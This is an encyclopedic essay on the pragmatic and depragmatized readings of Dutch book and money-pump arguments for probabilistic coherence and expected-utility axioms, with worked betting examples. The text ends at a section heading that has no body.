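# Pragmatic and depragmatized readings of Dutch book and money-pump arguments

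## How a sure loss is built from bets and trades

Dutch book arguments and money-pump arguments are closely related arguments about what rationality requires. Dutch book arguments concern belief. If an agent's confidence in various propositions breaks the laws of probability, someone can offer it a set of bets, each acceptable to it, that together lose it money whatever happens. Money-pump arguments concern preference. If an agent prefers quince to apple, pear to quince and apple to pear, someone can offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leave it worse off for certain. Philosophers and economists have used these results to argue that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and its preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The arithmetic is simple and undisputed, but people disagree about whether the loss is itself the irrationality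 or only a sign of it.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey started the Dutch book tradition in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", where he remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book (a combination of bets) against anyone who broke the laws of probability. The remark was so brief that philosophers still argue about what he meant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later published the first proof of the underlying theorem. It is unclear why a losing book is called Dutch. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports a story about canny Dutch merchants of the 17th century but calls it speculative.

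### Putting a price on a belief

A degree of belief, or credence, is how confident an agent is in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A hypothetical ticket connects this number to behavior. The ticket pays 1 unit of money if proposition A is true and nothing if A is false. The agent's betting quotient for A is the price at which the agent would buy or sell the ticket.

Schwarz's introductory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple reason to expect the price to match the credence. For an agent with credence 0.30 in A, the ticket pays 1 unit with probability 0.30 and nothing with probability 0.70, so its expected payoff is 0.30 units. In the agent's view, a lower price favors the buyer, a higher price favors the seller, and a price of exactly 0.30 is fair.

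Tickets can come in any size, called the stake, S. Someone who buys a bet on A with stake S at betting quotient q pays qS, and so gains S − qS if A is true and loses qS if A is false. With a stake of 10 and a quotient of 0.30, the buyer pays 3 and either gains 7 or loses 3. The seller's gains and losses are the reverse.

The standard set-up idealises by equating credences with betting quotients and by assuming that the agent will buy or sell a bet at the same price, whereas a real bookmaker sets different prices for buying and selling.

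Three axioms then say what it takes for credences to be probabilities:

1. Non-negativity: no proposition has a probability below 0.
2. Normalization: a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1.
3. Finite additivity: if X and Y cannot both be true, the probability of "X or Y" is the probability of X plus the probability of Y.

The three axioms imply that no probability can exceed 1. A proposition and its negation exclude each other and together make a tautology, so their probabilities add up to 1, and neither can be negative. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. Preferences are also called coherent when they obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which is a different condition.

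A single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for an agent that violates either of the first two axioms. Suppose an agent prices a ticket at −0.20. Selling at that price means paying the buyer 0.20 to take the ticket, and the agent owes a further 1 if the proposition is true, so it loses either 0.20 or 1.20. Now suppose the agent prices a ticket on a tautology at 0.90. It sells the ticket for 0.90 and must pay out 1, losing 0.10. If it had priced the same ticket at 1.10, it would have bought for 1.10 something certain to return 1, and again lost 0.10.

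### Three bets that lose 0.10

Building a sure loss from a violation of additivity takes a combination of bets. Suppose three candidates are standing in an election, A is the proposition that the first wins, and B is the proposition that the second wins. An agent prices A at 0.30, B at 0.30 and "A or B" at 0.70. Since A and B can't both be true, additivity requires the last price to be 0.60.

A bookie who sees these prices sells the agent a ticket on "A or B" for 0.70 and buys a ticket on A and a ticket on B from the agent for 0.30 each. The agent's gains and losses are as follows.

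| What turns out true | "A or B", bought at 0.70 | A, sold at 0.30 | B, sold at 0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| B | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Neither | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

Holding a ticket on A and a ticket on B is equivalent to holding a ticket on "A or B", since exactly one of the two pays if either proposition is true. So the agent has bought a payoff for 0.70 and sold the same payoff for 0.60. It is down 0.10 as soon as the tickets change hands, and whatever it later collects on one side it pays out on the other. The loss is proportional to the stakes, so with tickets that pay 1,000, the agent loses 100.

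The agent considers each of the three bets fair on its own. It expects the ticket on "A or B" to gain 0.30 with probability 0.70 and to lose 0.70 with probability 0.30, which averages to zero, and the two sales also average to zero. (This calculation assumes that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1, which is already part of the probability calculus; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Brian Hedden with drawing attention to this.) Together, the three bets guarantee a loss.

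If every transaction is reversed, the agent sells the ticket on "A or B" for 0.70 and buys the tickets on A and on B for 0.30 each. It takes in 0.70, pays out 0.60, and is 0.10 richer in all three cases. Its prices make these bets as acceptable to it as the original ones, so the same mismatch that lets a hostile bookie take 0.10 from the agent would let a generous or careless one give it 0.10.

The three bets above lose the agent money in every possible case, so the bookie needs no inside information about the election. Someone who knew the winner could take money from almost anybody, but those bets would be certain to lose only given the actual result. The bookie also doesn't need to be clever, or even to know the agent's prices. Hájek points out that a fool or a benefactor could sell the agent the same losing set by accident.

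### The theorem and its converse

The example is an instance of the Dutch book theorem: if an agent's betting quotients violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees the agent a net loss. The cases above contain nearly all of the proof. The rest replaces the particular numbers with letters and has the bookie swap buying and selling when the price of "A or B" is too low instead of too high.

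The theorem alone gives nobody a reason to obey the axioms, because it does not rule out that coherent agents are open to a sure loss too. If they are, obeying the axioms protects nobody. Hájek calls this omission a gaping loophole. He compares the argument to a warning that anyone who breaks some rule will eventually die, which is true, but also true of anyone who keeps the rule.

The converse Dutch book theorem is that if an agent's betting quotients obey the probability axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved it independently. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), Kemeny wanted to justify the axioms that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and others had laid down for inductive probability, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Kemeny showed that obeying the axioms is both necessary and sufficient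 for having fair betting quotients. In *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), Lehman looked for the conditions under which a book is not "dutch", a term taken from professional bookmakers. Lehman credited de Finetti with the substance of the basic theorem.

The same example shows the idea behind the converse. Suppose the agent corrects its price for "A or B" to 0.60. If the outcomes A, B and "neither" are given weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the average net payoff is zero for a ticket on A bought at 0.30, a ticket on B at 0.30 and a ticket on "A or B" at 0.60. It is also zero for selling the tickets, and for trading them at any stakes. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so every combination of these bets averages to zero too. Numbers that are all negative cannot average to zero, so no bookie can find a combination that makes the agent lose in every outcome.

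The reasoning breaks down with the original prices. The tickets on A and B average to zero only if A and B each have a weight of 0.30, which leaves 0.40 for "neither". With those weights, a ticket on "A or B" bought at 0.70 averages to −0.10, which is the agent's loss.

Together the two theorems draw a line between agents that some set of bets can exploit and agents that no set can. The line is a little less sharp than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several places where it depends on definitions:

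- If normalization covers only the tautologies of elementary logic, an agent can obey the axioms while giving 0.90 to "nothing is both red and green all over". It then sells for 0.90 a ticket that must pay 1.
- Kemeny and Lehman allow only finitely many bets.
- An agent may obey the axioms and break some further norm, such as a rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, for which philosophers have constructed Dutch books of their own.

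Hájek thinks a weaker converse is enough for the argument. If every incoherent agent is exploitable and at least some coherent agents are not, that is already some reason to favor coherence.

### Three swaps and three cents

Dutch books test only credences, so an agent with perfectly coherent credences could still have an absurd pattern of preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that Dutch book arguments place no constraint on preferences. Money pumps test preferences, and the simplest form involves no probabilities.

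The research organisation AI Impacts gives an example with fruit in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). An agent prefers quince to apple, pear to quince, and apple to pear, each by more than a cent's worth. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and 1 cent, then a pear for the quince and 1 cent, and finally an apple for the pear and 1 cent. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with the apple it started with and 3 cents less. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after a hundred rounds the agent has lost 3 dollars.

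The pump works only if the agent will pay some amount, however small, to act on each preference. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explicitly assumes that whoever strictly prefers one thing to another would also prefer a slightly worse version of it. Otherwise the agent could avoid the loss by never paying for anything.

Cyclic preferences can arise from comparisons that are each sensible on their own. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) give an early money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, an example they owed to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A Mr. S. is choosing between three university posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate because the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers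 assistant to full professor, because that difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the rank. A department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move up to full professor, then points out that he would rather be an assistant.

The rule that Mr. S. and the fruit trader's customer break is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the theory that a rational agent ranks its options by their average value, weighted by probability. Three of the axioms matter most here:

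- Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers pear to quince and quince to apple also prefer pear to apple.
- Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefer one of them or be indifferent between them.
- Independence requires that an agent that prefers pear to apple also prefer a lottery with pear as one of its prizes to the same lottery with apple in pear's place.

A fourth axiom, continuity, rules out options so good or so bad that no probability could balance them against others. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, outcomes can be given numerical values such that the agent ranks every gamble by its average value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, on the ground that rationality governs only the judgments an agent has and does not oblige the agent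 to have one about every pair of options. Gustafsson believes that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

The three-swap pump is the simplest version. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid it by stopping partway, so Gustafsson uses more elaborate money pumps designed to work against agents who look ahead.

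### From a theorem to a norm

The Dutch book theorem is a mathematical result about bets, and no such result can establish on its own that one ought to have coherent credences. Hájek writes out the usual argument step by step, and only one of its premises is the theorem. The other three, each of which needs a defence, are that the agent's credences match its betting prices, that having such prices makes it susceptible to losses to a bookie, and that anyone so susceptible is irrational.

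The agent with prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 loses 0.10 if someone offers it the three bets, it takes all of them, and they all run in the direction that hurts it. Nothing in the theorem makes any of this likely. The agent may never meet a bookie, may turn down the offers, or may by luck be on the side that gains 0.10. Even if the agent finds each bet acceptable, it follows that it should accept all three together only on the package principle, the assumption that a set of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth singly. Money-pump arguments also need a further premise to get from the fact that a certain series of trades would cost the agent 3 cents to the conclusion that its preferences are at fault.

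Philosophers have filled the gap in three main ways. On the pragmatic reading, incoherence is bad because it exposes the agent to loss, so the 0.10 loss is itself what the agent should avoid. On depragmatized readings, the sure loss only reveals a defect in the agent's valuations or beliefs, which exists even if no one bets. Brian Skyrms finds this view in Ramsey's remarks on inconsistency, and in *Coherence* he accordingly treats doubts about whether a cunning bettor is likely to turn up as doubts about a "dramatic device". On the operationalist reading, betting prices define degrees of belief, and the prices must be coherent before they measure anything.

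## The pragmatic reading, on which incoherence exposes an agent to loss

On the pragmatic reading, an agent that prices the three election tickets at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 has made a practical mistake, because those prices leave it open to losing 0.10 for nothing. The full argument has four steps:

1. An agent's credences determine which bets are acceptable to it.
2. By the Dutch book theorem and its converse, incoherent credences make some surely losing set of bets acceptable, and coherent credences make none acceptable.
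3. Openness to a certain loss, when coherent credences would have prevented it, is a practical defect.
4. So an agent's credences ought to be coherent.

The second step is mathematics, so the dispute is over the first and the third.

An agent's betting price can differ from its credence. Hájek describes someone who needs 1 dollar to catch a bus home and will gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds for a chance of getting it. Ramsey noted that people won't bother to bet for trifles, while de Finetti wanted to limit the stakes so that the prospect of a large loss would not distort the price. Together, these two concerns leave a fairly narrow range of usable bets. Wolfgang Schwarz gives another case in a 2018 blog post, *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*. An agent may be 90 percent sure that it will buy no bets today, but it shouldn't pay 0.90 for a ticket on that proposition, since buying the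 ticket would make the proposition false.

One way to avoid the trouble with money is to pay out the bets in utility, a measure of how much the agent values things. Hájek objects that the usual way of measuring utility makes the Dutch book unnecessary. It relies on a representation theorem, a kind of result that goes back to Ramsey, which shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, its choices fit some probability function and some set of utilities. Anyone who accepts those axioms already has an argument for coherent credences.

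The claim that openness to loss is a defect also needs qualifying, because a certain loss can be the best option available. As Hájek points out, losing a penny for sure is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. The problem with the three election bets is that refusing them all would have left the agent better off whoever won. An option is dominated if another available option is better in every possible case. In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) formulates the premise as the claim that credences are irrational if they require an agent to choose dominated options.

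### Agents that have to name their prices

Ramsey thought that people are, in a sense, betting all the time. Someone who goes to the station bets that the train will run, and would stay at home if they were not confident enough. If the trip is worth 10 to the traveler and getting to the station costs 4, going amounts to paying 4 for a bet that pays 10 if the train runs. This makes sense only if the traveler's credence that the train will run is above 0.40. So credences serve as prices even for people who never use a bookmaker.

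The pragmatic argument is strongest when someone chooses the stakes in order to make the agent lose. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described such a case in *A Modified Dutch Book Argument* (1976). In a forced betting situation, the agent must post betting quotients and then bet at them, while an opponent chooses the size of each stake and which side the agent takes. The agent cares only about the money and values every unit of it equally. Jackson and Pargetter argued that incoherence is irrational in this situation, and then that it is irrational in every situation.

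Even the claim about forced betting needs a further assumption about what the opponent wants, which the rules don't specify. An opponent who wishes the agent well can choose the side of each bet that favors the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent with reason to expect this would do well to post incoherent prices.

When both sides of a bet try to win as much as they can, an incoherent agent can make a sure gain only if its opponent makes a mistake. But if the agent may decline bets, its incoherent prices need not cost it anything. Incoherence reliably leads to actual loss only if the agent has to bet against a skilled opponent who is trying to win. Since the opponent sets the stakes, the loss can then be large enough to bankrupt the agent.

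De Finetti proposed a game that combines these conditions, and Hájek gives a simplified version. The Agent moves first and assigns a number to each of several outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. The Dutchman sees the numbers, then sets the stake of a bet on each outcome and decides whether the Agent buys or sells it. The Agent's score is its highest net payoff across the outcomes, and the Dutchman's score is the negative of that.

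Suppose the Agent assigns a probability of 0.30 to each of the three candidates, exactly one of whom will win. The Dutchman buys a ticket on each for 0.90 in total, and one ticket must pay 1, so the Agent scores −0.10. If the Agent instead assigns 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the Dutchman can do no better than to stake nothing. Only the Agent's best outcome counts toward the score, and because these probabilities are coherent, no bets at them can make the Agent lose in every outcome.

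Only coherence matters in this game. An Agent that assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to the three candidates is equally safe from certain loss, even if the first candidate is hopeless. It would still probably lose a lot of money to anyone who had followed the campaign.

The nearest real equivalent is a market maker, a firm that continuously posts prices at which it will buy and sell. Many traders look for arbitrage, a risk-free profit from mismatched prices, so a market maker can't count on a shortage of cunning bettors. It protects itself by selling at a higher price than it buys. Suppose it prices tickets on A, B and "A or B" at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70, then buys at 0.02 below those prices and sells at 0.02 above them. A trader can sell it a ticket on "A or B" for 0.68, buy tickets on A and B from it for 0.32 each, and keep 0.04. If the margin is 0.04 instead, the trader receives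 0.66 and pays 0.68, so the trade is no longer profitable. Traders can therefore exploit incoherent prices only when the mismatch exceeds the combined margins on the tickets they trade.

A good reason to post coherent prices may not be a reason to have coherent credences. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara raised this problem for forced betting in 1979. Suppose an agent knows that a proposition is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, and has a credence of 0.70 that it is true, while its opponent knows the answer. If the agent posts 0.70, it loses 0.30 if the proposition is true and 0.70 if it is false, an expected loss of 0.42. If it posts 1, it loses nothing if the proposition is true and 1 if it is false, an expected loss of 0.30, so it does better to post 1. But 0.70 may well be the more reasonable credence, since it reflects the agent's evidence and certainty does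 not.

*In Defence of the Dutch Book Argument* (1985) answers Kennedy and Chihara by adding a condition: when the opponent chooses a side, he must know nothing about the proposition that the agent doesn't also know. Without extra knowledge, he can't be sure of picking the winning side. Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) similarly requires that the cunning bettor, who knows the agent's prices, have no information about the world that the agent lacks. But if the axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, an agent with credence 0.70 in one violates them, and under the new condition nobody in the betting situation is in a position to make it lose money.

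The pragmatic argument works for agents that must bet, care only about money, and face capable, self-interested opponents with no extra knowledge. Such agents do best to post coherent prices. Jackson and Pargetter extended the verdict to everyone else by a principle of universalizability, roughly that what is irrational for one agent is irrational for others. But incoherent prices were foolish in the betting situation because of the opponent, so the principle gives no reason to extend the verdict to an agent that has no such opponent or can decline to bet.

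### Czech books

Incoherence opens an agent to sure gains as well as sure losses. Reversing the three election bets gives the agent 0.10 whoever wins, and any incoherent prices allow a sure gain in the same way. Hájek uses the term "Czech book" for a set of fair bets that guarantees the agent a gain. A parallel argument would be that an agent ought to be incoherent, because only incoherent agents are open to a sure gain.

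The parallel argument is as mathematically sound as the original. The averaging that protects a coherent agent from sure losses also rules out sure gains. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems an equally good reason to be incoherent.

Hájek's repair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is to widen the range of bets. The usual theorems cover only bets that the agent considers exactly fair. But an agent willing to buy a ticket on A for 0.30 would be happier to buy it for 0.25, so the theorems ought to cover every bet that the agent considers fair or favorable, which changes one of the four theorems.

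| Theorem | Fair bets only | Fair or favorable bets |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book: for any incoherent agent, some set of bets guarantees a loss | True | True |
| Converse Dutch book: for a coherent agent, no set guarantees a loss | True | True |
| Czech book: for any incoherent agent, some set guarantees a gain | True | True |
| Converse Czech book: for a coherent agent, no set guarantees a gain | True | False |

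If agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones, an incoherent agent can still make all the bets it could make before, so some sets of bets still guarantee it a loss and others a gain. A coherent agent's expected gain on each fair or favorable bet is zero or more, so no combination can lose in every outcome, but some can now win in every outcome. Suppose a coherent agent prices tickets on A, B and "A or B" at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60, where A and B can't both win, and someone offers it a ticket on "A or B" for 0.55. If it buys that ticket and sells tickets on A and B for 0.30 each, it is 0.05 ahead whoever wins.

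If agents accept bets they consider fair or favorable, both coherent and incoherent agents can be guaranteed a gain, but only incoherent agents can be guaranteed a loss. The argument that sure gains favor incoherence therefore has the same gap that the Dutch book argument would have if coherent agents were also open to sure losses.

The repair works only if the agent is offered bets at prices other than its own. In a forced betting situation, every bet is at the agent's posted betting quotient, so each is exactly fair rather than favorable. Only an incoherent agent can then be guaranteed a gain by a generous opponent or a loss by a hostile one. In such situations, the pragmatist has to appeal to the opponent's self-interest instead.

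### An incoherent agent that no bookie can exploit

Both the original argument and the repaired one assume that an agent's credence is the price at which it finds a bet fair. Brian Hedden challenged this in *Incoherence without Exploitability* (2013). He thinks an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value by its own credences, even if they are incoherent. If an incoherent agent does this, the prices it finds fair can differ from its credences.

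Pettigrew illustrates the point with Cináed, who is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 20 percent confident that it won't. Someone offers him 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The price is above his credence in rain, so on the usual premise he should sell. But he would lose 0.35 if it rained and gain 0.65 if it didn't. The expected value of selling is therefore 0.60 × (−0.35) + 0.20 × 0.65 = −0.08, so by that measure he should refuse.

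By the same calculation, Cináed breaks even on a ticket on rain at 0.75 and one on no rain at 0.25. These prices add up to 1, so a bookie can't use them to make a Dutch book against him, even though his credences add up to only 0.80.

Pettigrew replies that accepting a Dutch book is only one way of choosing badly. Suppose Cináed has credence 0.60 that it will rain, 0.20 that it won't, and 1 in the tautology that it will either rain or not rain. He can choose between a certain 0.90 and an option that pays 1.00 if it rains and 1.01 if it doesn't. By his credences, the certain sum is worth 0.90 and the other option about 0.80 (0.60 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 1.01). He therefore takes the 0.90, although the other option would pay more whether or not it rains.

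Pettigrew proved that expected value always ranks an option above any option it dominates if and only if the agent's credences are probabilities or are probabilities scaled down by a common factor. So the argument works against every incoherent agent except those whose credences are all too low in the same proportion. Cináed would be one of these if he gave the tautology a credence of 0.80 instead of 1.

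Pettigrew returns to betting prices for agents that give credence 0 to a proposition's negation. Suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry tomorrow, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and Esther has 0.99. By expected value, both should pay up to 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, since neither puts any weight on losing. Pettigrew thinks it is obvious that Dima may refuse to pay 0.99. If so, an agent with credence 0 in a proposition's negation should price the proposition at its credence, even if maximizing expected value would lead to a different price. An agent with credence 0.80 in a tautology and 0 in its negation will then sell a ticket for 0.80 that is certain to pay 1.

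Pettigrew's argument about dominated options has no Czech book counterpart. When one of two options is better in every case, a coherent agent always takes it, so an incoherent agent can do no better.

### Whether a costly belief is a defective belief

Even if incoherent credences lead to bad choices, it does not follow that they are defective as beliefs. Hájek distinguishes the conclusion that an incoherent agent is irrational from the conclusion that it is epistemically irrational, meaning that it falls short of the standards for belief rather than action. He presumes that defenders of the probability axioms want the epistemic conclusion.

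David Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences break the probability axioms. Incoherence would then lead to great harm, but the torture would not make it a fault in anyone's thinking. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, considers the Dutch book argument unsuitable as an epistemic justification because it is pragmatic.

Pragmatists answer that credences are partly for guiding action. Pettigrew gives credences two roles, representing the world and guiding decisions, and he thinks incoherent credences perform badly in both. For the first role he uses a separate argument, that for any incoherent credences there are others certain to represent the world more accurately. The Dutch book argument concerns the second. The Thought Police could just as easily torture people for being coherent, whereas Cináed loses because he relies on his own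 credences to compare two payoffs. Armendt describes the stigma of a sure loss as passing to the betting quotients that produced it, and so to the agent's beliefs.

This answer covers only credences that guide choices in the expected way. Schwarz tries to extend the epistemic conclusion to other credences. For any incoherent agent X, he imagines an agent Y that has the same credences and cares only about the money from the bet in front of it. Y accepts a Dutch book from a bookie and loses money it could have kept. Y's desires are odd but not irrational, and Y always maximizes expected utility, so the fault must lie in its credences. Whether a belief is epistemically rational doesn't depend on what the believer wants, so the same credences are at fault in X.

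Schwarz has some reservations about this argument. Y cares about each bet separately and not about the total, so it is hard to say why losing money overall would be a mistake for Y. If Y did care about the total, the loss would clearly be a mistake, but then Y might add up the three bets and turn one down.

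## The sure loss as a sign of contradictory valuations

An agent can reveal a contradiction in its prices without losing anything. The agent that prices tickets on A, on B and on "A or B" at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 will buy a ticket on "A or B" for 0.65, because it thinks the ticket is worth 0.70. If it is then offered a ticket on A together with a ticket on B for 0.65, and it adds up what it thinks each is worth, it gets 0.60 and refuses. Both offers cost 0.65 and pay 1 if either candidate wins, so the agent has accepted and refused the same bargain under different descriptions.

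According to the first depragmatized reading, this double valuation is the defect in incoherent credences, and a Dutch book only puts it on display.

### Ramsey, Skyrms and Armendt

In a famous passage, Ramsey first writes that degrees of belief that break the laws of probability would be inconsistent, because they would violate "the laws of preference between options". He gives two of these laws. One is transitivity. The other, put in terms of fruit, is that an agent that prefers a pear to an apple can't prefer a certain apple to a gamble that yields a pear in one case and an apple in the other. The choices of anyone who broke such laws would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey calls absurd. He adds only after this that a cunning bettor could make a book against this person. Armendt thinks it very plausible, though not inevitable, that Ramsey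 meant the book to illustrate a situation that was already bad.

Skyrms made this interpretation prominent. Hájek quotes him describing the laws of probability as conditions for "the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". The Dutch book follows as a corollary. If an agent has two prices for one arrangement, a bettor can sell the agent the arrangement at the higher price and buy it back at the lower, as the bookie did with the election tickets.

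Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time. He thinks the norm against it stands on its own, independent of the harm the inconsistency does, and that it is hard to find a more secure principle from which to argue for it. He therefore has no further argument to offer someone who sees nothing wrong with having two prices for one thing. But the pragmatic reading also takes something for granted, namely that throwing money away is a fault.

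The Czech book is not a problem for this reading, because the agent's sure gain comes from the same mismatch as its sure loss, and either one reveals the fault. Defenders of this reading therefore do not need to assume that the opponent is greedy, or to widen the range of bets, as Hájek did to save the pragmatic argument. The fault does not depend on betting at all, since an agent that refuses every bet still has the two prices.

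Rewards and punishments also have no bearing on whether incoherence is a flaw. If someone offered the agent a fortune to stay incoherent, it might do well to accept. Armendt says that rational choice would then have led to irrational belief, and the belief would be just as flawed even though it was profitable. He also doesn't think that an agent with this flaw must be confused or blameworthy, since the inconsistency may be minor or hard to spot in a complicated situation.

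Making three bets takes time, so a critic might say that the agent changed its mind between bets. Armendt compares this to someone who is criticized for contradictory beliefs and replies that he may have changed his mind while expressing them. Even if he did, that doesn't show that holding contradictory beliefs at one time is acceptable. Likewise, the prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 are meant to be the agent's prices at a single moment, and the sequence of bets helps illustrate that they conflict.

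### Whether coherent agents are free of the fault

An argument from double valuation also needs a converse premise, that coherent agents do not value one payoff at two prices. If they did, becoming coherent would not remove the inconsistency. Hájek holds that every Dutch book argument needs a converse premise, but his outline of the argument he finds in Skyrms and Armendt has none. The outline keeps the first two premises of the usual argument, that credences match betting prices and that incoherent prices allow a Dutch book. It adds that an agent open to a Dutch book evaluates the same state of affairs inconsistently, depending on how it is presented, and that such inconsistency is irrational. Neither added premise guarantees that a coherent agent evaluates consistently.

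When the number of tickets is finite, the averaging argument behind the converse Dutch book theorem can show that an agent with coherent prices values the same payoff equally under different descriptions. If the prices are coherent, a single set of weights on the outcomes makes every ticket's price equal to its average payoff. Two collections of tickets that pay the same in every outcome then have the same average payoff, and so the same total price. An agent that corrects its price for "A or B" to 0.60 values the payoff at 0.60 under either description.

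The result applies only to the prices of bets, not to cyclic preferences like those of Mr. S. over the university posts. Ramsey's wording covers both faults, since he counts any violation of his laws of preference as inconsistency. Hájek finds this more plausible for transitivity than for continuity, which theorists impose largely because it makes the mathematics work.

### Bets that are worth more or less together

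The agent at the start of this section has conflicting valuations only if it adds its prices of 0.30 for the ticket on A and 0.30 for the ticket on B. Holding both tickets is the same as holding a ticket on "A or B", but an agent can accept this and deny that the pair is worth the sum of the tickets' separate values. Suppose it values the pair at 0.70, the same as the ticket on "A or B". Each payoff then has only one value. If a bettor buys the ticket on A for 0.30, the agent will ask 0.40 for the ticket on B, and the Dutch book fails. Whether the agent has contradicted itself therefore depends on what it would ask for the pair, which the three original prices do not determine.

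The missing step is the package principle, which Frederic Schick attacked in 1986 and Patrick Maher in 1993. In Armendt's counterexample, a man has 2 dollars and needs 1 dollar for the bus, but he would rather take a cab, which costs 6. He will risk 1 dollar to win 6 if a die shows a six, because he can still ride the bus if he loses. He would make the same bet on a five, but he won't make both bets, since losing both would mean walking home.

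The prizes may also be worth much more together than separately. Hájek imagines two bets that each pay too little to buy a bus ticket but together pay enough.

In another of his cases, making one bet affects the outcome of the other. A man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour he has reason to be less confident about her mood. He can therefore reasonably pay less for a ticket on her mood after betting on Labour than before.

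Hájek sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to save the argument when bets can interfere with one another. If they count only sets of bets that don't interfere as Dutch books, the Dutch book theorem is false, since an agent might violate the axioms only on propositions where bets do interfere. If they instead limit the conclusion to agents whose bets don't interfere, some violations of the probability axioms escape criticism.

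Infinite packages cause even more trouble. Hájek reports a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much as she can. For each piece, she does better to take it than to leave it, whatever she does about the others, yet if she takes them all she is expelled. She can therefore judge each piece worth taking and the whole lot not worth taking without contradicting herself. Cases like this weaken arguments for extending additivity to infinitely many propositions, because those arguments need infinitely many bets, whereas the argument for ordinary additivity needs only three.

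### Armendt's defence of additive value

Armendt answers the die bets by arguing that dollars are a poor measure of what the man stands to lose, because a dollar that saves him from walking home is worth more to him than the other dollar. Each single bet is also worth more to him than its terms suggest. He would accept a smaller prize, since winning 4 dollars is enough for the cab, or would listen to the bettor's bad poetry in order to get the bet. The bets were better than fair for him, so the odds he accepted were not his fair betting quotients.

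Suppose the bets pay out in amounts of value, and their terms are adjusted to make each one exactly fair to the bettor. He might still refuse the pair because he minds two losses together more than twice as much as one. But doubling the stake on a single bet also doubles the possible loss. If his betting quotient doesn't vary with the stake, and he would risk 1 unit to win 6 on a five, he should also be willing to risk 2 to win 12. Anyone who refuses the pair because of the compounded loss should already have objected to the assumption that the quotient stays the same.

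The proviso comes from the view that how confident someone is doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A sailor may take more care over a storm forecast than a pedestrian with an umbrella, but on this view the extra care reflects how the sailor values the outcomes and makes decisions. If so, a critic who gives up additivity because of compounded losses rejects the Bayesian idea of a degree of belief, not just one argument about it. Armendt admits that he can't prove the view from neutral assumptions.

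Armendt's defence works when a package is worth less than the sum of its parts, but in the election example the package is worth more, which compounded loss can't explain. Armendt gives an example of this type, in which someone will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrower policies that together cover the same risks. A homeowner might pay 70 dollars to insure against fire and flood together but only 30 dollars for each policy by itself. He acknowledges that his assumption that belief is insensitive to stakes doesn't rule this out. He replies that such cases would undermine an argument meant as an illustration only if they were common. This reply seems reasonable if the aim is only to make coherence attractive, but it is too weak to show that every agent with prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 contradicts itself.

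Expected utilities add up, so if an agent's preferences obey the axioms of a standard utility theory, the value of a package of bets paid in utility is the sum of the values of its members. But Armendt notes that a critic can ask where this additivity comes from. Richard Jeffrey said that one axiom of his own theory "is there because we need it", and that the plausibility of the result justifies it. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom, is another likely target. Schick makes the same objection to money-pump arguments, which assume that the agent values each trade as though the others weren't happening.

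Skyrms concluded that a serious critic of Dutch book arguments has to question utility theory too. Armendt agrees that the two approaches face similar doubts and thinks that each helps the other, because utility theory shows that the result generalizes beyond betting, and the betting story gives a reason to regard the probability function that utility theory derives from preferences as a measure of belief.

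### Incoherence with only one price

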